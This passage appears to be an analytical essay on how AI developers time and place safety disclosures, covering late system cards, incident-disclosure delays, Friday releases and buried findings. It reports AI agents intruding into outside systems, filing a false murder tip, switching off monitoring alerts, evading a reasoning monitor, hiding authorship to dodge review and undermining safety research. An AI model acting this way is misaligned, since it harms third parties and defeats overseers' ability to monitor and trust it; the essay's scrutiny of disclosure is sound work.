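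Google said it would use the early group's feedback to improve the safeguards before public release, so a final report on 30 September would have described safeguards that were still changing. But the company could have published a provisional one and updated it, as other developers do.

Zvi wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card was 14 pages long and the accompanying safety report was 217, and he approved of having both.

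Other developers increasingly cover several models in one document, which makes the lag between any single model's release and its safety report harder to define. Anthropic wrote one card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and it restricts Mythos 5.1 to selected users. According to *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's page of safety documents, the company documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card and added updates for two other GPT-6 models in October. An addendum can be enough for a small change. In that case, the lag depends on the addendum's date, because the original card may be older than the model.

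### Promises without dates

Most of the complaints about late cards in 2025 cited voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. They promised to include safety tests, limitations and effects on society. That October, Google and others accepted a G7 code with a similar commitment to report on their systems' abilities and limits.

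Developers made looser commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised "public transparency" about how they assess safety, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. xAI signed these commitments but not the White House ones, so critics had less to hold it to when Grok 4 came out.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these pledges promise reports but set no deadline. A developer that publishes a report three weeks after releasing a model can therefore say it kept its pledge, and Google called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". Developers can also dispute which models the White House wording covers. OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 was not more powerful than the state of the art, and a model that only selected partners can use is arguably not a public release.

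Critics judged lateness by the industry's custom of publishing the card alongside the model. Bankston wanted lawmakers to replace that custom with enforceable rules. One such law, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Every release in the tables came before that date.

A legal deadline is weaker when the company controls the event that starts it. Under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, for example, the clock starts when the company decides that an attack is material. If the deadline for a system card ran from general release, a developer could keep a model in preview for months without having to publish one. If it ran from the first access by any partner, developers would have to describe safeguards they hadn't finished. Requiring a short card at first outside access and a full report at general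 release would avoid both problems. Google described a similar policy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the short card three weeks after people had started using the model.

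## How quickly, and on which days, do AI developers disclose incidents?

In the second half of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions, such as entering other organisations' computer systems. Like profit warnings, these disclosures are bad news with a known date. But a company knows its profit before announcing it, whereas the developers often learned of an incident only months after it happened. Measuring how quickly they disclosed incidents therefore requires four dates.

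| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face found it first | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, one not reached | 30 July |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August | Unknown | 9 September |
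| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. It disclosed the intrusion within a week of the first activity, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

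That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three more intrusions, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

### Slow to find or slow to tell?

A company can choose when to disclose an incident only after discovering it, so the delay before discovery has to be separated from the delay between discovery and disclosure. Three cases have enough dates to measure both.

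| Days | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Notice to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's oldest July case | 85–114 | 3 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 14 | 97 |
| Philadelphia police | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

The total times are similar, but Anthropic was unaware for most of that time, while OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for at least six weeks before it became public.

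A Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Nearly all of that delay was in detecting the incident, which Anthropic reported to the police nine days after it was detected.

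Slow detection is still a failing, though a different one from slow disclosure. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its July review, so the evidence was already in its records. It acknowledged that watching the tests as they ran, or reading the logs more thoroughly, would have exposed the problem sooner. Its fourth incident took even longer to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the incident to January and its discovery to August.

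The Medicare case is the clearest example of slow disclosure. An OpenAI agent had obtained non-public files from an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to Australia's parliament. The company emailed the agency responsible at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. That was mid-morning on 9 September in San Francisco, so the hour doesn't suggest that OpenAI was trying to avoid notice.

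The usual figure for this delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure is counted from the American date of the event to the Australian date of the email, but using either country's dates for both gives 83 days.

OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that the agency had set up to receive security tips. The inbox attracted hoaxes, and the agency checked it once a day. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government therefore accounts for most of the two weeks between notice and publication. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

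None of this explains the delay of at least 29 days before the email. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI waited until it knew more, but doesn't show that it was waiting for a quieter day.

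### Cases that others disclosed first

Some incidents became public without the developer disclosing them. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Reuters also found that OpenAI had acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders reported them.

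OpenAI had decided not to publish the wiki case, so this was withholding rather than delay. Its reason has some merit, because a developer that has described one kind of misbehaviour might see little value in announcing every repetition. But the owner of a particular wiki can't learn from a general description that their wiki was affected.

OpenAI was more candid about its disclosure habits on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six further cases of misalignment, meaning that a model does something its developer did not intend. According to ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and said it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or had put them in the system card for a new model. Waiting to combine cases delays bad news even if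 nobody chooses a quiet date to release it.

OpenAI said it had observed the six behaviours in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that one.

The Medicare portal was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. Under the new framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Waiting has a security benefit, because publishing before the victim has repaired its website could help other attackers, but it also means that cases with victims may reach the public last.

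Any list of published incidents makes developers seem to disclose faster than they do, because the cases with the longest delays are still missing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and not all the incidents were successful attacks.

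Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a much larger number. Her sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have harmed anyone. A developer could not sensibly announce each one separately, so it needs some rule for choosing which to make public.

### What the law requires

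Four sets of rules give an idea of how quickly companies could disclose incidents. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks applies to listed companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the code's deadlines. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

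| | Time allowed | Clock starts when | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-K on a cyberattack | 4 business days | The company judges the attack material | The public |
| EU code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to people, property or the environment | The developer becomes aware | EU and national authorities |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The developer discovers the incident | State authorities |
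| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | State authorities |

Only the 8-K goes directly to the public, so a developer could meet every deadline in the three AI rules and still choose the day the public finds out. If a developer doesn't search its records, none of these deadlines starts to run.

Many of the 2026 cases may fall outside the AI rules. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a false tip in a spam folder is not one of these. The Next Web points out that the wiki posts do not fit neatly into the EU code's categories either.

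The deadlines are still a useful measure of speed. Anthropic identified its three July incidents by Friday 24 July and published on Thursday 30 July, four business days later. The Philadelphia case took nine business days to publish. The Medicare case took at least 43 calendar days from discovery to publication, and the notice to Australia alone took longer than the longest limit in the table.

### Were there too many Fridays?

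Several of these disclosures came out on a Friday, the day companies release their worst earnings news. This count includes a date if, on that day, a developer published or confirmed an unauthorised action by its own model that the public could not previously have linked to that developer. Cases released on the same day count once, and weekdays follow US time.

| Date in 2026 | Weekday | Developer | Case |
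|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Tuesday | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Thursday | Anthropic | Three organisations |
| 5 August | Wednesday | Meta | Another company |
| 9 September | Wednesday | Anthropic | Fourth incident |
| 16 September | Wednesday | OpenAI | Six reports |
| 18 September | Friday | Google | Three companies |
| 24 September | Thursday | OpenAI | Medicare portal |
| 25 September | Friday | OpenAI | US government websites and users' images |
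| 9 October | Friday | Anthropic | Philadelphia police and a second government website |
| 20 October | Tuesday | OpenAI | Agents that switched off monitoring alerts |

Most of the dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and the last comes from Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026). The count is provisional because the timeline stops on 23 October and the table has no entry for November.

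The rule leaves out the German wiki, which Reuters reported before OpenAI confirmed it. It also leaves out the detailed account Anthropic published on Friday 23 October of how its Mythos 5 model behaved in a British government test. The UK AI Security Institute had reported an incident with that model on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the October account appears to describe the same incident.

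Three of the ten dates are Fridays. If each weekday were equally likely, the chance of three or more would be

1 − (0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸) = 0.32

or about one in three. Adding 23 October makes it four Fridays in eleven, with a chance of 16%. Neither result is unusual.

Outsiders also influenced some of the dates. Google confirmed its case after questions from the Wall Street Journal, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach. Without those two, two of the remaining eight disclosures fell on a Friday, and chance would produce at least that many half the time. Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October is the clearest example of a developer choosing a Friday, because the company told the Philadelphia police two days earlier that it planned to publish on that date.

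Ten dates are too few to detect anything but a very strong preference for Fridays. At least five of the ten would have to be Fridays for the probability of getting that many by chance to fall below 5%. Even if developers released 40% of their incidents on Fridays, twice the expected share, a sample of ten would include five or more Fridays only 37% of the time.

The calculation also treats the dates as independent, which they are not. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and the same testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. OpenAI's disclosures on 24 and 25 September came from one continuing review. Counting them as a single disclosure on the Thursday leaves two Fridays among nine disclosures, and the probability of getting at least two by chance is 56%.

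Choosing which disclosures to count after seeing their dates can change the answer completely. The Associated Press lists events on six dates from 18 September onwards, and four of them are Fridays, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the run starts with a Friday, includes the 23 October account and omits the Tuesday disclosure of 20 October. The inclusion rule used here was also chosen after the dates were known. A fairer test would fix the rule now and apply it to disclosures from 2027.

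Most publication times are unknown, so we can't test whether developers favor evenings. News coverage shows only the latest time a disclosure could have been published. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) was published at 6 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 16 September. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) was out by 5:21 p.m. on Friday 9 October.

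### Did the Friday disclosures get less coverage?

There is little sign that Friday disclosures received less coverage. The Associated Press timeline includes all three of them, but only four of the seven disclosures made on other days. It omits Anthropic's fourth incident, OpenAI's six reports and the monitoring alerts, all of which came out on a Tuesday or Wednesday.

The Philadelphia story also lasted through the weekend. The Associated Press covered it on the Saturday (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*), and outlets in Canada and Greece carried it too. The police had added to the coverage by issuing their own statement before Anthropic's report appeared. They did so "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A developer that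 must warn the people affected can't fully control when the news breaks or who announces it first.

The subject probably mattered more than the weekday. A false murder tip is more newsworthy than a fourth intrusion much like the previous three. Anthropic's Thursday disclosure in July also drew a strong reaction, including a call in Congress for a hearing, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. To measure any effect of the weekday, researchers would need to compare counts of articles and readers for incidents of similar seriousness, as deHaan and colleagues did for earnings, but there are not yet enough incidents to match.

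## Are unfavourable findings placed deep inside AI safety reports?

Some unfavourable findings are placed deep inside the reports, but so are many favourable ones. In two long system cards from the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put some of their worst findings on the first few pages and others in the body. Anthropic treated good and bad news less equally in its launch announcement, which left out most of the bad news.

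The cards are long enough to hide unfavourable findings in. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon has only 14 pages, but it came with a 217-page safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has at least 79 pages. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, the blogger dadaam counted 243 pages in that model's card and another 59 in a report on its risks. Anthropic's 9 June card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, has 319 pages.

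*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 cards containing about 476,000 words in total. The system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems. A company could bury a bad result in a long card or leave it out of a short one, and a long card also gives outsiders more to check, so length doesn't show whether a developer is being open.

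### A test of placement

Critics who call a finding buried usually point to a single paragraph. But most of a 319-page document is a long way from the front, so a fairer test also asks where the good news is:

1. List the most unfavourable findings, such as a serious danger or a result worse than the previous model's, and the most favourable ones.
2. For each, record the page and whether it appears in the launch post, the summary, the body or an appendix.
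3. Compare the two lists.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and gives Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to selected partners. The tables show the results of applying the test to their shared card and Anthropic's launch post. If a finding is missing from the executive summary, the tables list the page of the passage or section that reports it, though the card may mention it briefly on an earlier page.

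| Unfavourable finding | Launch post | Executive summary | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups build biological or chemical weapons | In part | Yes | 3 |
| It handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models | No | Yes | 3 |
| It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task | No | Yes | 4 |
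| A hidden safeguard weakened some of its answers | No | No | 13 |
| A determined state could have a significant chance of getting at its biological abilities, for example by stealing the model | No | No | 18 |
| British government testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards | Yes | No | 66 |
| It was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research | No | No | 129 |

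| Favourable finding | Launch post | Executive summary | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its cybersecurity safeguards are extremely hard to break | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| It got the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | No | Yes | 4 |
| It set records on a wide range of ability tests | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| It gave far fewer dishonest summaries of its own code than an earlier model | No | No | 155 |
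| It came first on a test of difficult programming | Yes | No | 256 |

The last two page numbers come from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that went through the card on the day of release.

The executive summary includes three of the seven unfavourable findings and three of the five favourable ones, but with so few findings, that difference means little. Page numbers are poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted to hide, because the good news about the model's abilities is in a chapter that starts on page 251, after chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and misbehaviour. For 16 days, the executive summary also mistakenly overstated the risk from misalignment, calling it "low" when the body called it "very low".

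The launch post is less balanced. It includes three of the five favourable findings but only two of the seven unfavourable ones, and one of those only in general terms. Some imbalance is normal because an announcement is partly an advertisement, and Anthropic did volunteer that the British testers had made progress against its safeguards. But it also promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards", then described three that it said would notify users whenever they took effect and left out a fourth that would not.

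At any given depth, a finding is also easier to spot if its heading describes it. The table of contents on page 5 lists an example in which Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Anyone who skims the contents will see it, although the details are on page 40. The section on page 129 is titled "External testing from the UK AI Security Institute", which gives no hint of what the testers found.

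### The same test on GPT-5.6

OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. The first point, on page 1, includes the unfavourable finding that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks. But OpenAI began that point with the news that the models had not reached its highest level of cybersecurity risk, so someone who reads only the first sentence of each point will miss the unfavourable finding.

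The opening summary also includes three favourable findings. OpenAI described the safeguards as its most robust so far, said the cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity, and judged the models better at fixing security flaws than at exploiting them.

Three smaller setbacks appear only in the body. The models did worse than GPT-5.5 on deliberately difficult requests for gory content (page 6), and OpenAI forecast that violations of its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% (page 7). The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites of users' data, which OpenAI called "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 0.88 (page 10). If the score is the share of tests a model passed, failures rose from 12% to 17%, or by about 40%. On a stricter measure that also required the model to complete the task, Sol did as well as GPT-5.5.

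OpenAI didn't put every improvement ahead of the setbacks. It reported an expected rise in sexual content and an expected fall in bad answers about mental health in the same sentence. All three setbacks are in the first ten pages, so a reader could find them in half an hour.

In both cards, the summary includes some serious findings and leaves out others, so neither simply puts good news at the front and bad news at the back. These lists are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence, because the findings were chosen after the cards had been read, and another reader might choose differently. A proper study would cover more developers and have several people rate the findings without knowing their page numbers. Google, for example, sometimes splits its reporting between a short card and a long safety report, so the researchers would also need to check which findings appear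 in the short card.

### The hidden safeguard on page 13

Anthropic's fourth safeguard was aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, for example by building systems to train them. It made the model give these users weaker answers without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

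Readers found the paragraph quickly. Someone posted the card on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and 52 minutes later a reader quoted Anthropic's statement that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Within hours, AI researchers and policy experts were complaining about it on social media. Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

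Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when Fable 5 handed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and software developers would get a reason for any refusal. The company kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that its terms already banned customers from using its models to build competing ones, and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction.

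The paragraph is on page 13, in the introduction and within the first 5% of the card, although Goldman described it as "buried" and Willison wrote that Anthropic had "tucked" the policy away. The safeguard was hard to notice mainly because Anthropic left it out of the launch post and the executive summary, which are all that many people read.

One journalist covering the restriction missed its disclosure. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said the model's documentation did not mention the restriction.

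Anthropic rewrote the section on 11 June and removed the old paragraph from the card. The changelog on page 2 records that the company changed the safeguard, but not that the first version was invisible to users. The longest remaining discussion of that version seems to be on page 250, in a chapter about the model's welfare. Someone reading the card today could easily miss why people were angry.

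### What outside reviewers found

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, published a detailed review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. The reviewers assessed the card rather than the models, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card made the model look safer than the evidence did. The main example is the finding from the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether the model would work against safety research on its behaviour. The reviewers also thought the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. They wrote that Anthropic had reported these setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

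The criticism is strongest for safety research. The executive summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and does not mention the sevenfold increase. The comparison and the increase could both be accurate, since the summary covers many kinds of behaviour. The increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Simula's article does not give. A rise from 0.5% to 3.5% would be much less serious than one from 10% to 70%.

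For self-harm, the criticism is about wording more than placement. Anthropic reported the setback on page 3, but only after saying that the models generally performed much like earlier ones. It also said that changes to the standing instructions in its own app had largely dealt with the problem. That is less reassuring for people who use the models through another company's software, which may have different instructions.

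On prompt injection, the executive summary puts Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on some tests, then highlights its record on another. Readers have to work out for themselves that Mythos 5 did worse than one of the two earlier models on those first tests.

The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance "without explicitly telling users". This is true of people using the first version of Fable 5, who could not tell when the safeguard had weakened an answer, but Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card. Anthropic's change after the protests resolves this objection, but not the one about the setbacks.

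Simula's reviewers also found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and thought Anthropic gave more information than its rivals did about how its models compared with those of other companies.

### Short cards and missing subjects

A short card is easier to read but may leave more out. Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's, and was not confident that its tests would detect new dangers. He did find setbacks in it. On one prompt injection test, the model's success rate fell from 99.8% to 96.3%, so it failed about 18 times as often. The card's introduction says that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (OpenAI, 2026). Both can be true, because a company can add protection around a model that has itself become easier to trick.

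Many smaller developers leave out safety almost entirely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design and the computing power it needed, but only about 65% covered safety testing, often superficially. The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A reader who searches for one heading can therefore miss the same kind of information under another.

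*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the same site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run. It found safety information for 75.2% of them, often in the middle of a general description file. Popular models had no more of it than others. The amount depended mostly on which company had made the model, so company habit may explain more than decisions about individual findings.

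These surveys measure whether a subject appears, not how openly a developer discusses it. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% of the points on a checklist. But Campsie and colleagues wrote that xAI had not published an extensive card for any model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026. A company can apparently score well on a checklist with fairly brief documents.

### Which deep findings become news?

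The reaction to page 13 suggests that placing bad news deep in a long card is a poor way to hide it. Specialists read the cards as soon as they come out. Zvi reviewed the Fable 5 card within days, and Digital Applied's list from the day of release includes a result from page 206. In that test, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught every act of sabotage, but the model escaped detection 9.2% of the time if it stopped writing its reasoning down. Language models make bad results easier to find, since anyone can give one the file and ask it to list every result that got worse.

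But specialists skip things too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi told readers he would skim whatever had changed little since the previous cards. That is sensible with 319 pages to read, but it could lead him to miss a few new sentences in a familiar section, as investors did in companies' annual reports.

We also hear about findings placed deep in a report mainly when someone has noticed them, so famous cases make it seem that such findings are noticed more often than they are. Goldman and Quiroz-Gutierrez both wrote about the card in its first week, and neither mentioned the sevenfold increase or the risk that a state might steal the model. Their articles were about one dispute, so this does not show that every journalist missed these findings. A better test would be to list the worst findings in a card first and then count how many appeared in the news within a week.

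How deep a finding is placed in a report may matter less than who it affects. The hidden safeguard weakened answers for AI researchers, the people most likely to read a system card. They had a personal reason to complain and knew how to get attention. A greater tendency to undermine safety research might eventually harm far more people, but it caused nobody an immediate loss.

Putting a finding in a separate document can also keep it out of view. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The admission appeared prominently in the report's opening summary, but a reader who opened only the 243-page card would not have seen that summary. In the September card for Fable 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic said on page 2 that the summer's incidents had increased its uncertainty.

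### Why omissions are harder to find

Anyone can check a complaint about placement by opening the document at the right page. When a result is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer got a bad result, thought the result unimportant or never ran the test. In Milgrom's theory, buyers should assume the worst about missing information, but only if they know the seller has it.

Readers can sometimes find an omission by comparing documents. The CAISS reviewers noticed from earlier cards that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Zvi noticed that OpenAI's charts showed GPT-5.5 Pro beating the ordinary GPT-5.5 but left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers couldn't tell how much the Pro version had improved.

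A missing test can have an innocent explanation. Developers drop tests when every new model gets nearly full marks, and they rename or combine categories. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that it had merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". Without that note, two categories would seem to have disappeared. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because its methods had changed, so readers at least know that this result is missing.

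Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use, and that this was common across the industry. Zvi proposed that every developer run every test that any of them runs. Readers would then know which results to expect and could ask about any that were missing.

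## Do AI developers have the same reasons as listed companies?

AI developers share some of these reasons, but most have had no daily share price to protect. A safety report may also be late or obscure for reasons other than concealment. The developer may have launched in a hurry, believed the model needed no report, waited for lawyers and security staff, or put the report off because nobody would penalise the delay. Each explanation leads to different expectations about which reports are late, when they come out and what they contain.

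| Explanation | Which reports are late | On which days | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Those with the worst findings | When few people are watching | Bad findings deeper than good ones |
| Haste | Those for rushed or closely spaced launches, whatever the findings | Whenever staff finish | Errors and gaps in good and bad results alike |
| Sincere view that no report is needed | Those for previews and minor models | At general release, or never | Little detail, or a reference to another model's card |
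| Legal and security review | Those that involve victims, or details an attacker could use | When the review ends | Gaps where details would be dangerous |
| Weak penalties | Any that no law requires by a fixed date | No particular day | Less detail wherever the law asks for none |

Weak penalties don't give a developer a reason to be late, but they make it easier to act on any other reason it has. Fines would probably make both secretive and hurried developers more punctual, so an improvement after New York's RAISE Act takes effect would not show whether a developer had been late because it was secretive or because it was hurried.

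### Telling concealment from haste

Three of the eight flagship cards compared earlier came out more than a week after the model. If haste or chance decided which ones were late, their findings should be no worse than the others'. To test this, people who didn't know the dates could pick the three cards with the worst findings. By chance, they would pick all three late cards only once in 56 tries, but at least two of them 29% of the time. A perfect match would therefore give a fairly clear answer, but anything less would give almost none.

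Even if bad findings and late system cards matched perfectly, the cause could be innocent. Staff need time to repeat a worrying test and work out what went wrong, much as accountants need longer to close a bad quarter. The date the tests ended can help show whether testing caused a delay. By OpenAI's account, the tests of deep research ended before its launch, so they can't explain the late card, though slow writing or review could.

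Mistakes are also evidence of a developer's motives, because a developer that wants to hide bad results should make few errors that hurt its own image. For 16 days, the summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 card overstated the risk from misalignment, an error that looks like the result of haste.

Google said that its full reports would follow general release. OpenAI published a card with the research preview of GPT-4.5, so it did not treat a preview as a general excuse to wait. Its reason for not writing a GPT-4.1 card was that the model was minor. If OpenAI sincerely exempts minor models, it should do so whatever the tests find, and outsiders could check whether it also skips reports for minor models with good results.

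Review is a better explanation for the incident reports than for the cards. Giving victims time to repair their websites can justify a delay in publishing, but not a delay in telling the victims, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach.

### David Robinson's account

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. He resigned around the start of October 2026. His essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", is dated 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

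Robinson blamed haste, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying this "guarantees periodic failures". He also thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found that nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

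David Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of hiding safety reports or releasing them on quiet dates, either in the long extracts from his essay that Zvi published or in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He wrote that the company published its reports "with each major launch". He described his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

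Robinson's complaint is useful evidence of haste but weaker evidence against concealment. He was responsible for the reports, so an accusation of concealment would have partly implicated him. His complaint was also about safety work in general. If a company insists on having a card ready for launch day, haste may make the card thin or careless rather than late.

At least one of the cards does not seem to have hidden much. Zvi thought the GPT-6 Astra card was "screaming that things are horribly wrong" to anyone prepared to listen. According to Zvi, Robinson was its lead writer.

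OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint. This reply addresses the complaint about pace, but not whether staff have enough time to write the reports. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success.

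Earlier departures fit the same explanation. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in May 2024 complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Miles Brundage, who left later that year, now regrets helping to popularise the term iterative deployment. He thinks companies should learn from real use, but objects when they release systems with known flaws just to ship sooner. A company that does this may think the flaws aren't worth a delay, and may have no wish to hide them.

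### Critics who infer intent

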